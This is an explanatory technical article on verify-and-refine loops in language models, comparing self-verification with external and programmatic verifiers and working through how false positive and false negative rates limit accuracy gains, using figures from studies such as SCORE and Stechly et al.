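# Strong external verifiers versus self-verification: how false positives limit iterative refinement in language models

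## What is a verify-and-refine loop, and how can its verifier be wrong?

A verify-and-refine loop improves a language model's answer after the model has written it. A verifier judges the draft and, if it rejects it, a refiner rewrites the draft and the verifier judges again. This repeats until the verifier accepts a version or the loop reaches its limit on rounds. Researchers have built such loops for school arithmetic, programming and, by 2026, open problems in mathematics. The verifier's judgment matters because a draft it accepts becomes the answer and gets no further revision.

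### One problem, step by step

*Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2024) includes this problem in the prompts for its experiments: Betty is saving for a wallet that costs $100 and has half of the money. Her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. How much more does she need?

The draft adds $15 and $30, gets $45, subtracts that from $100 and answers $55. The verifier's verdict is "incorrect", and the critique explains why: the draft left out the $50 that Betty had at the start. The refiner now has the problem, the draft and the critique in front of it. It adds $50, $15 and $30, gets $95, and answers $5. The verifier reads the new version, judges it correct, and the loop stops. (Zhang and colleagues allowed only one revision and skipped the second verdict. Many later systems go round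 several times.)

If the verifier had accepted $55, the loop would have stopped with a wrong answer, and no later step would have checked it. If it had rejected $5, the refiner would have been told to fix a correct answer. The refiner might have made the answer wrong, or it might have produced $5 again and had it accepted at the next check. Most of the limits on these loops arise because wrongly accepting an answer ends the loop, while wrongly rejecting one prolongs it and risks losing a correct answer.

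### Who does what

In a verify-and-refine loop, a generator writes the first answer, a verifier judges it without seeing the reference answer, and a refiner rewrites what the verifier rejects. One model can do all three jobs under different prompts. Either the refiner or the verifier can write the critique. Zhang and colleagues trained their refiner to write the critique and the correction in one pass, whereas in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025), the verifier writes a "bug report" for the refiner to work from.

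Refinement is different from resampling. Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *GLoRe*, define a refinement as a new solution that the model generates from both the question and the draft. Resampling uses only the question. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They do not count it as self-correction when a system samples many answers and takes a vote or picks the top-ranked one, because this process doesn't edit any answer.

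Refinement is the natural choice for Betty's wallet because the draft is missing only one number. When a draft rests on a bad idea, keeping it in view may do more harm than good, so some systems choose between refining the draft and starting over. QED, an open-source system for writing mathematical proofs (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026), diagnoses each failure to decide what to do next. If the plan of the proof is sound, QED rewrites the proof under the same plan. If the plan has gaps, it revises the plan. If the whole approach is flawed, it makes a new plan from scratch, though the planning model still has access to the earlier failed plans.

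Separating these jobs took about a year to become normal. In the self-refinement methods of early 2023, a single model wrote a draft, commented on it and rewrote it. That helped with style, such as politer wording or tidier code, and several groups reported gains in reasoning too. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined where the reasoning gains came from. The experiments it re-examined had used the correct answers as the verifier, to decide when the loop should stop. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. When the model had to decide for itself, one round of self-correction lowered its score to 75.1%.

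Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and correcting mistakes separately. The models of the time were poor at finding a mistake but fairly good at correcting one when given its location. If so, the same model doesn't need to do both. Shridhar, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *The ART of LLM Refinement*, trained a small model to decide when a draft needed work and left the rewriting to a much larger one. Havrilla and colleagues divided refinement further into when to refine, where in the solution to start, and how to make the change. By 2026, dividing the work this way is common. In Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind (2026), the generator, verifier and reviser are separate components. The verifier passes a solution that it judges correct, sends one that needs minor fixes to the reviser, and sends a critically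 flawed one back to the generator.

### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier is the generator itself with a new prompt. Huang and Yang tried this on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They prompted the verifier to look for errors but not to repair them. An optional step removes unfounded complaints from the bug report, and the system accepts a solution only after it passes five checks. The system solved five of the six problems with each of three leading 2025 models, using the same model in every role. Huang and Yang call their verifier "quite reliable", but they did not measure its error rates.

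A second option is a copy of the generator with extra training as a judge. Zhang and colleagues took solutions from the base model, labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a copy to predict the label. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a newer method that uses reinforcement learning to reward the model when its judgment of its own candidate solution matches the true label. Both the re-prompted model and the fine-tuned copy are self-verifiers.

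An external verifier is any checker other than the generator. It can be a stronger model, as when Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 check the work of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. But it doesn't have to be stronger or even larger. Shridhar and colleagues trained a judge with 7 billion parameters and used it to check models at least ten times that size. An external verifier can also be an ordinary program, such as a test suite, which runs code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, or a proof checker, which tests every inference in a formal proof.

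A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer. A language model acting as judge can't guarantee this because each verdict is a prediction, although better models make fewer mistakes. *Turing Agent* (2026) distinguishes formal proof checking from the approach of two current mathematical agents, Danus and Ansatz, which build up stores of intermediate results that a language model has reviewed. A test suite is sound only if passing it guarantees that a program is correct for every possible input, and passing rarely guarantees that. A wrong program will pass if it handles all the chosen inputs correctly.

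Proof checkers come closest to a verifier that is never wrong. Systems such as DeepMind's AlphaProof accept a proof only if the kernel of Lean certifies it (*Theorist Toolbox*, 2026). Lean is a language for formal proofs, and its kernel is the small core program that checks them. It doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. For *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), one language model drafted the argument and another turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean, but only the kernel guaranteed that the proof was correct.

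That guarantee covers only the formal statement that the checker received. The checker cannot determine whether this is the statement anyone wanted proved. An and colleagues saw this problem in proofs written in ordinary language, where models would change a quantifier, add an assumption or prove a special case, and then present a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A mistake in translating a problem into Lean can have the same effect, so a system can accept a wrong answer to the original question even when its checker is sound for the formal statement.

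A sound verifier can also reject good answers. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, point out that a rule-based check may treat "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers. A proof checker rejects a correct idea if the formal write-up has a gap.

Experimenters can also use an oracle verifier, which checks answers against the true labels. It isn't practical to deploy, because anyone who already has the correct answers doesn't need the loop, but experimenters can use it to measure how much a given refiner could achieve if the verdicts were perfect.

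### Two error rates and a trap in the names

Three numbers describe a verifier at work on a batch of answers. The base rate *p* is the share of answers that are correct before verification. The false positive rate *f* is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The false negative rate *m* is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Each answer then falls into one of four cells:

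| Verdict | The answer is correct | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | True positive: *p*(1 − *m*) | False positive: (1 − *p*)*f* |
| Reject | False negative: *pm* | True negative: (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) |

Lowering one of the two error rates usually raises the other. Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier estimates the probability that a draft is wrong, and the system revises the draft only if that probability is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more wrong answers but also sends more correct ones back for revision.

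From here on, "positive" means "accepted as correct", though the literature uses the term inconsistently. Papers on error detection often treat the error as the positive, so a false positive is a correct answer flagged by mistake, which the table calls a false negative. Havrilla and colleagues report high "false-negative rates" for a model that looks for faulty steps, meaning that it often marked valid steps as faulty. A reader who takes the error as the positive would think the model had missed real errors. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a theoretical paper, avoids the word and calls it a "soundness mistake" when a system returns an incorrect chain of reasoning.

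Reported false positive rates can also use a different denominator. An and colleagues report that QED's verifier had a false positive rate of 0 out of 17. The verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and human experts later agreed with all 17. This figure is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, whereas *f* is the share of wrong answers that were accepted. Both are zero here, but if one of the 17 had been wrong, the first would have been about 6% and *f* about 0.5%, assuming every rejected proof was wrong. The result is good, but 17 is a small sample. If the proofs were independent, a verifier whose acceptances were wrong 16% of the time would still have no errors in 17 acceptances about once in twenty tries.

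### From error rates to trust

Someone who receives an accepted answer wants to know how likely it is to be correct. This is the verifier's precision, and it comes straight from the top row of the table. Accepted correct answers make up *p*(1 − *m*) of the batch and accepted wrong ones (1 − *p*)*f*, so

precision = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

A verifier with *f* = *m* = 0.1 accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Given 1,000 answers, half of them correct, it accepts 450 correct answers and 50 wrong ones. Of the 500 answers it accepts, 450 are correct, so its precision is 0.90.

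If the same verifier checks 1,000 answers to much harder problems, of which only 50 are correct, it accepts 45 of the correct answers and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. Its precision is 45 out of 140, or about 0.32. The verifier is no worse than before, but about two thirds of the answers it accepts are wrong because it checked many more wrong answers. People most want a loop to help with hard problems like these, where the first draft usually fails.

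In the hard case, reducing false positives improves precision more than reducing false negatives. Eliminating false negatives raises precision only from 0.32 to 0.34, while halving the false positive rate raises it to 0.49. To get back to 0.90 with *m* unchanged, *f* would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5%. A sound verifier has *f* = 0, so its precision is 1 at any base rate, as long as it accepts at least one answer. These figures describe a single pass, and revision changes the base rate for the next round.

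A single score therefore describes a verifier poorly. In the hard case, a verifier that rejects everything is useless but has an accuracy, or share of correct verdicts, of 95%. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of the target class that the verifier catches, can also be high for a verifier that rejects everything. Tyen and colleagues tested models on chains of reasoning, about 85% of which ended in a wrong answer. They computed F1 once with "correct" as the target and once with "incorrect", then averaged the two scores, weighted by how often each label occurred. Labelling every chain incorrect scored 78, and many of the models scored lower.

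A verifier that accepts more wrong answers can still have a higher F1. Suppose half of the answers are correct. One verifier accepts every correct answer and a fifth of the wrong ones, and another accepts no wrong answers but rejects a fifth of the correct ones. Both are 90% accurate. With "correct" as the target, the first has an F1 of 0.91 and the second 0.89, even though one in six of the answers the first accepts is wrong. A similar mismatch appears in one of the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues. GPT-3.5 had a higher F1 as verifier than the small model's own self-verifier, 59.7 against 47.3, but the loop with GPT-3.5 lost 11.2 points of final accuracy, while the loop with the self-verifier gained 0.1.

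## How much more does a strong external verifier gain than self-checking?

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave each of two small models, Gemma-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, a refiner and then changed only the verifier. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, one of the models gained 0.4 percentage points when it checked its own answers and 6.2 points when GPT-4 checked them. This is a clean early measurement of the gap, but both models are far behind current ones, so the size of the gain is now mainly of historical interest. The errors behind the gain are more useful, though finding them takes some arithmetic.

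### How SCORE made its refiner

Zhang and colleagues wanted a small model to learn to correct its own mistakes without copying critiques from a stronger model. But small models write poor critiques of their own wrong answers, which leaves little to train on. Their method, SCORE, addresses this by showing the model a correct solution while it writes the critique.

For each training question, the researchers sampled ten solutions from the model, sorted them by final answer, and paired wrong solutions with correct ones. They then showed the model each pair and asked it to comment on every step of the wrong solution, using the correct one as a reference. Comparing a wrong solution with a correct one is much easier than finding the mistake unaided.

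Many of the critiques were still bad. Simple rules removed any critique that skipped a step, misquoted one, or failed to end with the correct answer. A second filter gave the base model the wrong solution and the critique, and kept the critique only if the model's revision was correct. On GSM8K, 14,499 of 56,843 critiques passed both filters for LLaMA, and 4,623 of 52,669 (less than a tenth) for Gemma.

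Zhang and colleagues then trained each model as a refiner on its own surviving critiques, each cut down to the first faulty step. In training and in use, the refiner saw only the question and the draft, not a correct solution. Asking LLaMA to comment on every step lowered its accuracy under the oracle verifier from 49.5% to 46.4% on a development set. Splitting critique and correction between two modules lowered it to 43.6%.

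The experiment tested this refiner separately with three verifiers: the fine-tuned copy of the generator, GPT-4 with four worked examples in its prompt, and an oracle. The refiner made only one revision, which became the final answer without being verified again.

### Where the points went

These are the accuracies on the 1,319 problems of the GSM8K test set:

| Verifier | Gemma-7B | LLaMA-2-13B |
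|---|---|---|
| None (first answers) | 36.3% | 37.2% |
| Self-verifier | 36.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4 | 42.5% | 41.4% |
| Oracle | 47.4% | 46.0% |

(LLaMA's oracle figure follows from two others: 62.8% of its first answers were wrong, and the refiner fixed 14.0% of those.)

LLaMA gains about four problems from checking itself. The most obvious reason is that its self-verifier called for revision on only 19.0% of drafts, although 62.8% were wrong. GPT-4 called for revision on 63.3%. But a verifier can reject the right number of drafts while rejecting correct ones and accepting incorrect ones, so these frequencies alone don't show much about a verifier's accuracy. Combined with the final accuracies, they give the error rates.

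Of every 1,000 LLaMA drafts, 372 were correct and 628 were wrong. GPT-4 rejected 633 drafts, and 15.6% of these, or about 99, were correct after revision. The loop finished with 414 correct answers, so the other 315 must be correct drafts that GPT-4 accepted. It therefore rejected 57 correct drafts, a false negative rate of about 15%. Its other 576 rejections were wrong drafts, so it accepted the remaining 52 wrong drafts, a false positive rate of about 8%.

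By the same calculation, the self-verifier had a false negative rate of about 5% and a false positive rate of about 73%, accepting roughly 456 of the 628 wrong drafts. The pattern was the same for Gemma, whose self-verifier accepted about 62% of wrong drafts, while GPT-4 accepted about 8%.

GPT-4 rejected three times as many of LLaMA's correct drafts as the self-verifier did, but still produced a much larger gain. With perfect verdicts, the refiner would have repaired 88 of every 1,000 drafts. At most 21 of the drafts that the self-verifier rejected ended up correct, so it missed at least 67 of those 88 repairs by accepting wrong drafts.

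GPT-4 fell short of the oracle mostly because of false negatives. It finished 46 correct answers behind. Had it rejected the 52 wrong drafts it accepted, the refiner would have fixed only about seven of them at its usual rate. The remaining 39 or so must be correct drafts that GPT-4 rejected and the refiner then broke, which is about two thirds of the correct drafts the refiner received. Zhang and colleagues credit GPT-4's success to its fewer false positives, which do explain its lead over the self-verifier.

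They also conclude that the loop is "largely bottlenecked by the verifier rather than the refiner", which seems too strong. Even with perfect verdicts, 83% of Gemma's wrong drafts stayed wrong. When they replaced the trained refiner with Gemma under a plain prompt, the gain from perfect verdicts was only 1.4 points, compared with 11.1 with the trained refiner. The refiner's skill limited the possible gain, and the verifier determined how much of it the loop achieved. Their experiment on training data fits this reading, since training LLaMA's refiner on more critiques helped, up to about 10,000 examples, when GPT-4 or the oracle was the verifier, but made no difference with the self-verifier.

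The gap also appeared on problems that neither the refiner nor the self-verifier had trained on. On 181 easier problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, Gemma's accuracy stayed at 27.1% with its self-verifier but rose to 39.2% with GPT-4 as the verifier and 44.2% with the oracle. On two multiple-choice sets of commonsense and science questions, LLaMA's accuracy fell by 0.1 and 0.3 points with its self-verifier and rose by 9.7 and 2.2 points with GPT-4.

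The weak self-verifier's estimates evidently worked better as weights in a vote than as a reason to stop or revise. When Zhang and colleagues sampled ten solutions per problem from LLaMA and weighted the votes by these estimates, accuracy on GSM8K rose to 44.3%, higher than for a single draft revised with GPT-4 as the verifier. Adding refinement raised it to 46.0%. Some of that gain would have come from voting alone.

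### A higher F1 and a worse result

The comparison in which GPT-3.5 had the better F1 but made the loop worse comes from an appendix to the SCORE paper. The generator there was LLaMA after further training on its own correct solutions, which raised its first answers to 42.7%. Zhang and colleagues tried five verifiers:

| Verifier | F1 | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-verifier | 47.3 | +0.1 |
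| GPT-3.5 | 59.7 | −11.2 |
| GPT-3.5, ten verdicts combined | 63.6 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4 | 89.2 | +3.6 |
| Oracle | 100.0 | +8.7 |

(The accompanying text puts the result with GPT-4 at 45.1%, but the table has 46.3%. The table is probably right, since 42.7 plus 3.6 is 46.3, and GPT-4 comes second to the oracle either way.)

In a loop with one revision, only needless revision of correct answers can explain the damage that GPT-3.5 did. When a verifier accepts a wrong draft, the answer is as wrong as it would have been without the loop. Accuracy falls below the starting point only when the verifier rejects correct drafts and the refiner then breaks them.

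A loss of 11.2 points therefore means that GPT-3.5 rejected at least 26% of the correct drafts. The real figure must be higher, because some rejected drafts stay correct after revision and some incorrect drafts get fixed, which offsets part of the loss. If the refiner again broke about two thirds of the correct drafts it received, GPT-3.5's false negative rate was between 39% and 70%. This range is rough because the two-thirds figure comes from a different batch of drafts, which GPT-4 had picked out and which may have been easier to break. Even so, the low end is far above GPT-4's false negative rate in the main experiment, which was about 15%.

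The comparison also favours the self-verifier, because Zhang and colleagues chose its threshold for revision to maximise accuracy on a development set. They seem to have meant the accuracy of the final answers, since a threshold chosen for correct verdicts would have flagged many more than 19% of LLaMA's drafts in the main experiment. A threshold tuned this way can be set to accept nearly every draft, which limits how much accuracy revision can lose. GPT-3.5 had no such threshold, so part of the gap between +0.1 and −11.2 comes from comparing a tuned verifier with an untuned one. Combining ten verdicts removed more than half of the loss, which suggests that many of GPT-3.5's rejections were close to arbitrary.

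In a single revision, false positives leave wrong answers uncorrected that revision might have fixed, while false negatives send correct answers back for revision, which may make them wrong. The next section gives the general formula for the gain, and the one after it covers how more attempts change the balance between these effects.

### When the verifier is a program

GPT-4 is an external verifier but not a sound one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, used tasks where a short program can check any answer. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it must plan the moves that rearrange a stack of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the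 same puzzle with the names disguised.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 generated the answers, with 100 problems per task and up to fifteen rounds. In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 also judged its own answers and wrote the feedback, and each new prompt contained the full history of attempts. In the other conditions, a program judged the answers. These programs accept every correct answer and reject every wrong one, so on these tasks they amount to an oracle that anyone can deploy.

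| Task | First answer | Self-critique | Program, verdict only | Program, names first error | Program, same prompt up to 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-critique made three of the four results worse, and the programs improved all four. Stechly and colleagues also measured GPT-4's error rates as a judge, and these are surprising for anyone who expects false positives to do all the harm:

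| Task | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

Blocksworld had the highest false positive rate of the four tasks and was the only one where self-critique helped. In graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted few wrong answers, but it rejected 113 of the 118 correct colourings. A loop with that verifier finds a correct colouring, discards it, and continues with worse ones until it runs out of rounds. False negatives caused much of the harm in these experiments, and probably most of it in graph colouring.

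False positives still did harm, though. In the same test, 25 of the 30 colourings that GPT-4 accepted were wrong, so its approval was very weak evidence that a colouring was correct, despite the low false positive rate. In the Game of 24, the false positive rate was 10.4%. If each check were independent, a fifteen-round run that never produced a correct expression would end with a wrong one accepted about 80% of the time.

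GPT-4 sometimes rejected answers it had calculated correctly. Given expressions that all equalled 24, it calculated the value correctly for 81.6% of them but labelled only 79.1% correct. Its critiques of graph colourings also mentioned connections that weren't in the graph. A model that follows such a critique will try to fix an error that doesn't exist.

Stechly and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Cutting the program's feedback down to a bare verdict made almost no difference in three of the tasks, and they conclude that the content of a critique matters much less than earlier work had claimed. But in Blocksworld, accuracy rose from 60% to 87% when the program also named the first faulty step, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance even with only 100 problems. Listing every error gave 83%. Critiques seem to help when the model can act on them, as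 GPT-4 could for plans involving ordinary blocks.

The last step removed the feedback and the history altogether. GPT-4 received the same original prompt until the verifier accepted an answer. This kept most of the gain, and with 25 tries instead of 15 it reached 42%, 44%, 72% and 14%, better than any of the feedback conditions except in Blocksworld. It also kept token use low, because the prompt never grew. Without a verifier, taking the most common of 15 answers scored 6%, 14%, 42% and 4%, about the same as a single answer.

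In three of the four tasks, revising a draft with its faults spelled out was no better than starting again, as long as a reliable verifier could recognise a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues did not compare refinement with starting again, so part of their refiner's gain with GPT-4 as the verifier might also have come from asking again.

### Oracle labels and other flattering comparisons

Huang and colleagues found that early gains on GSM8K came from oracle labels, which made an even bigger difference on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when the true labels determined which answers to revise, but fell to 38.1% after one round when it made that choice itself. GPT-4 had less room to improve on GSM8K, but it also rose with the labels, from 95.5% to 97.5%, and fell to 89.0% after two rounds without them.

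An oracle protects every correct answer from revision and tells the model when its current answer is wrong. On a multiple-choice test, knowing that an answer is wrong helps a lot because it rules out an option. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so guessing at random among the untried options would fix half of the wrong answers in two rounds, taking GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%. Nearly all of GPT-3.5's gain was therefore available without any reasoning. GPT-4 gained 3.5 points, less than the nine it would have gained by guessing. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and compared their trained refiner with one that picked a different option at random. The trained refiner did much better, so elimination alone does not explain their multiple-choice results.

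Without the labels, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to make a correct one wrong than to correct a wrong one. Huang and colleagues also tried three different feedback prompts on GPT-4 Turbo, and each slightly lowered its accuracy from the initial 91.5%.

Huang and colleagues found two other reasons self-correction had looked better than it was. One was comparing methods with unequal response budgets. When both methods used nine responses on GSM8K, a debate between copies of a model scored 83.0% and a plain majority vote scored 88.2%. The other was a poor first prompt. In one writing task, the feedback prompt spelled out requirements that the original instructions had left vague. When Huang and colleagues moved those requirements into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8% and self-correction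 lowered it to 75.1%.

In their 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues sorted this literature by the conditions under which self-correction had worked. They found no study in which a model had successfully corrected itself on general tasks using feedback from a model that was only prompted. Self-correction did work where reliable external feedback was available, where the model had gone through large-scale fine-tuning, or where the task was unusually suited to it. SCORE doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Gemma became a useful refiner after fine-tuning on a few thousand critiques, but fine-tuning on labelled solutions didn't make it a useful verifier. The refiner also carried over to new datasets better than the verifier did.

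### Current models

The experiments described so far used models from 2023 and early 2024. Of their findings, the one that has held up least well is that self-checking makes reasoning worse, which was true of prompted models at the time but isn't true of models with enough training in verification. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes a proof, assesses it, and then revises it using that assessment, up to seven times. On problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, with 32 separate attempts per problem, the average quality of the final proofs rose substantially as more revisions were allowed. DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs by majority vote over 32 assessments, so a type of error that both the model and this verifier overlook would count as success. Even so, the measured improvement contrasts sharply with the collapse in performance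 that Stechly and colleagues saw.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* cites evidence that self-verification does not improve as models get larger or better at generating answers, and treats it as a skill to train directly. Without such training, models can become less accurate as they refine their answers. In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026), LLaMA 3.1-8B refined its own answers on nine benchmarks without labels, and its overall accuracy fell from 53.8% after two iterations to 50.9% after five.

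External verifiers still outperform self-checking in newer comparisons, though sometimes by a small margin. *RefCritic* (2025) used a trained 14-billion-parameter critic to check larger models' solutions to the 2025 AIME, a hard high-school mathematics competition. With 32 samples per problem, the critic raised the reasoning model QwQ's score by 1.5% over majority voting, while QwQ's critiques of its own solutions raised it by about 0.4%. Other models gained almost nothing from self-critique, or lost a little. The system used critiques only to choose among samples, not to revise them, so the results compare verifiers but don't test iterative refinement.

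*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) reports similar evidence from a working product, a business agent that checks its work by reading results back and recomputing them. Even with these external signals, the model that had produced a piece of work was a worse judge of it than an independent observer. A later section discusses whether the observer should come from a different model family.

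The closest recent match to SCORE's design comes from image generation. *LEDGE* (2026) uses a critic that compares an image with the prompt and writes an instruction for an editing model, which acts as the refiner. With the editor fixed, 50.3% of images passed an automatic test with the baseline critic, 59.1% with a trained critic and 64.4% with oracle instructions. The trained critic closed 63% of the gap between the baseline and the oracle even though these images contained objects absent from its training data. On images from a newer generator, SD3.5-Large, it closed only 27%. The comparison supports Zhang and colleagues' general finding that the same refiner does much better with a better judge, but here the quality of the advice varied as well as the verdict. A check of 40 apparent repairs per method confirmed 60% of the trained critic's and 80% of the baseline's.

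None of these studies repeats SCORE's comparison on a current language model, keeping the refiner fixed while switching the verifier between the model itself, a strong model and an oracle. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) instead keeps the verifier fixed and changes the model that writes the final answer. Qwen3-8B wrote two candidate solutions, a trained verifier assessed them, and a final model answered after seeing the assessment. With GPT-OSS-20B as the final model, the verifier's feedback raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 65% to 71%. With Qwen3-8B, it raised accuracy from 67% to 68%, a gain of less than one problem out of 30. The same feedback helped GPT-OSS-20B much more than Qwen3-8B, as the difference between SCORE's trained and prompted refiners would suggest.

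The more damaging type of error has also changed, at least in some settings. In 2023, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct colouring. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, finds that language models acting as verifiers now tend to accept too many wrong answers. It reports one such verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. There are exceptions, such as a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the error rates that Stechly and colleagues measured to a different model or task, where either rate could be higher or lower.

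*Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) studied models that edit the code behind technical drawings, with a second model checking the rendered image to decide whether each edit worked. These verifiers recognised most of the successful edits but were biased towards accepting failed ones, and each false acceptance ended refinement too early. Refinement still helped overall, provided the verifier was reliable enough to avoid stopping early and its feedback was specific enough to act on. The paper recommends using the verifier mainly as a critic if the generator is weak and mainly as a stopping rule if it is strong. This fits SCORE's numbers, since a strong generator produces more correct drafts that further revision could spoil.

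Sometimes even perfect feedback doesn't help because the refiner doesn't use it. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) tested a vision-language model that draws a box around an object in a picture, looks at the result and tries again. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the model's box with the true one before it tried again, which is a better hint than any verifier could give. The model neither used the true box nor rejected a deliberately wrong one, and kept relying on the text and its own previous guess.

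## How do verifier errors change accuracy, round by round?

One formula covers both the loop that GPT-4 improved and the loop that GPT-3.5 made worse. Its inputs are the base rate *p*, the verifier's error rates *f* and *m*, and two rates for the refiner. The repair rate *c* is the chance that revising a wrong answer makes it correct, and the damage rate *d* is the chance that revising a correct answer makes it wrong. If these rates stay the same from round to round, they also determine the accuracy ceiling, the level the loop approaches as it keeps running. In practice the rates often change, which can raise or lower the actual ceiling.

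### One round

A correct draft becomes wrong only if the verifier rejects it and the refiner then breaks it, which has probability *md*. A wrong draft becomes correct only if the verifier rejects it and the refiner repairs it, which has probability (1 − *f*)*c*. So

accuracy after one round = *p*(1 − *md*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*c*.

The round raises accuracy only if (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*c* exceeds *pmd*. Even catching every wrong draft doesn't help if the refiner can't repair any of them, and false negatives do no harm if it never breaks a correct draft.

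Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, ran a single round on 100 olympiad problems and recorded the fate of every rejected answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote one solution per problem, 52 of them correct, and also did the revising. Each verifier judged the same 100 drafts. The counts give all four rates:

| | Gemini judging itself | gpt-oss-20b judging |
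|---|---|---|
| False positive rate *f* | 7/48 = 0.15 | 21/48 = 0.44 |
| False negative rate *m* | 18/52 = 0.35 | 1/52 = 0.02 |
| Repair rate *c* | 9/41 = 0.22 | 12/27 = 0.44 |
| Damage rate *d* | 3/18 = 0.17 | 0/1 = 0 |
| Accuracy after the round | 0.58 | 0.64 |

For self-verification, the formula gives 0.52 × (1 − 0.35 × 0.17) + 0.48 × 0.85 × 0.22, or about 0.58. This has to match the measured accuracy, because on a fixed set of answers the formula only adds the answers that stayed correct to those that were repaired. Gemini accepted far fewer wrong answers than gpt-oss-20b did, but its loop still made fewer repairs, nine against twelve, and broke three correct answers. The repair rate evidently depends on the refiner, on which drafts the verifier rejects, and on how useful the verifier's critiques are.

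(The gap between 0.58 and 0.64 could easily be chance with 100 problems. Also, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews came back unreadable and counted as acceptances, so some of its false positives were technical failures.)

Gemini's damage rate was low only because it returned 15 of the 18 wrongly rejected answers unchanged. The three it changed all became wrong. If it had changed all 18 and they had all become wrong, *d* would have been 1 and accuracy would have fallen to 0.43, well below the starting point.

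Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, derive the same formula in terms of errors. Their verifier checks claims such as molecular formulas against databases, and when a claim fails, it gives the model the reference value. The new error rate is the old one times (1 − detection × repair), plus a term for damage, where detection is 1 − *f* and repair is *c*. For molecular formulas, the model started with an error rate of 22%, the verifier detected 82% of the errors, and the model repaired 97% of those. The formula therefore predicts an error rate of 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or about 4.5%, and the observed rate was 4%. This calculation leaves out damage, which could only raise the prediction, but rounding in the inputs is enough to explain the gap.

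The repair rate is so high because the verifier supplies the answer. For formation energies, a property of chemical compounds, the verifier detected only 19% of errors, and the error rate fell from 31% to 24%. Polat and colleagues then added a second detector that flagged a value when repeated samples disagreed. Detection rose to about 94% where the software could extract the values, but accuracy didn't improve. The new detector supplied no reference value, and only 46% of the flagged values were correct after regeneration. It also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values. The false positive rate fell sharply, but the repair rate also fell and the false negative rate rose.

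### Why a good generator is easier to harm

Rearranging the break-even condition gives

(1 − *f*)*c* / *md* > *p* / (1 − *p*).

The right-hand side is 1 when half of the drafts are correct, 3 when 75% are, and 19 when 95% are. It rises because a better generator produces fewer wrong answers to repair and more correct ones that revision can break.

If a verifier errs 10% of the time in each direction and 950 of 1,000 drafts are correct, it rejects 95 correct drafts and 45 wrong ones. About two thirds of the drafts it sends for revision were therefore already correct. If the refiner repairs 15% of the wrong drafts it receives and breaks half of the correct ones, the round lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. If only 400 of the 1,000 drafts are correct at the start, the same verifier and refiner raise accuracy by about six points.

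*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) proposes an audit that needs only two rates. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that end up correct, and the corruption rate is the share of initially correct answers that end up wrong. In a verify-and-refine loop, these equal (1 − *f*)*c* and *md*, respectively. An auditor can measure both by checking the same answers before and after the step, without a record of the verdicts, so the audit also works for steps that have no separate verifier.

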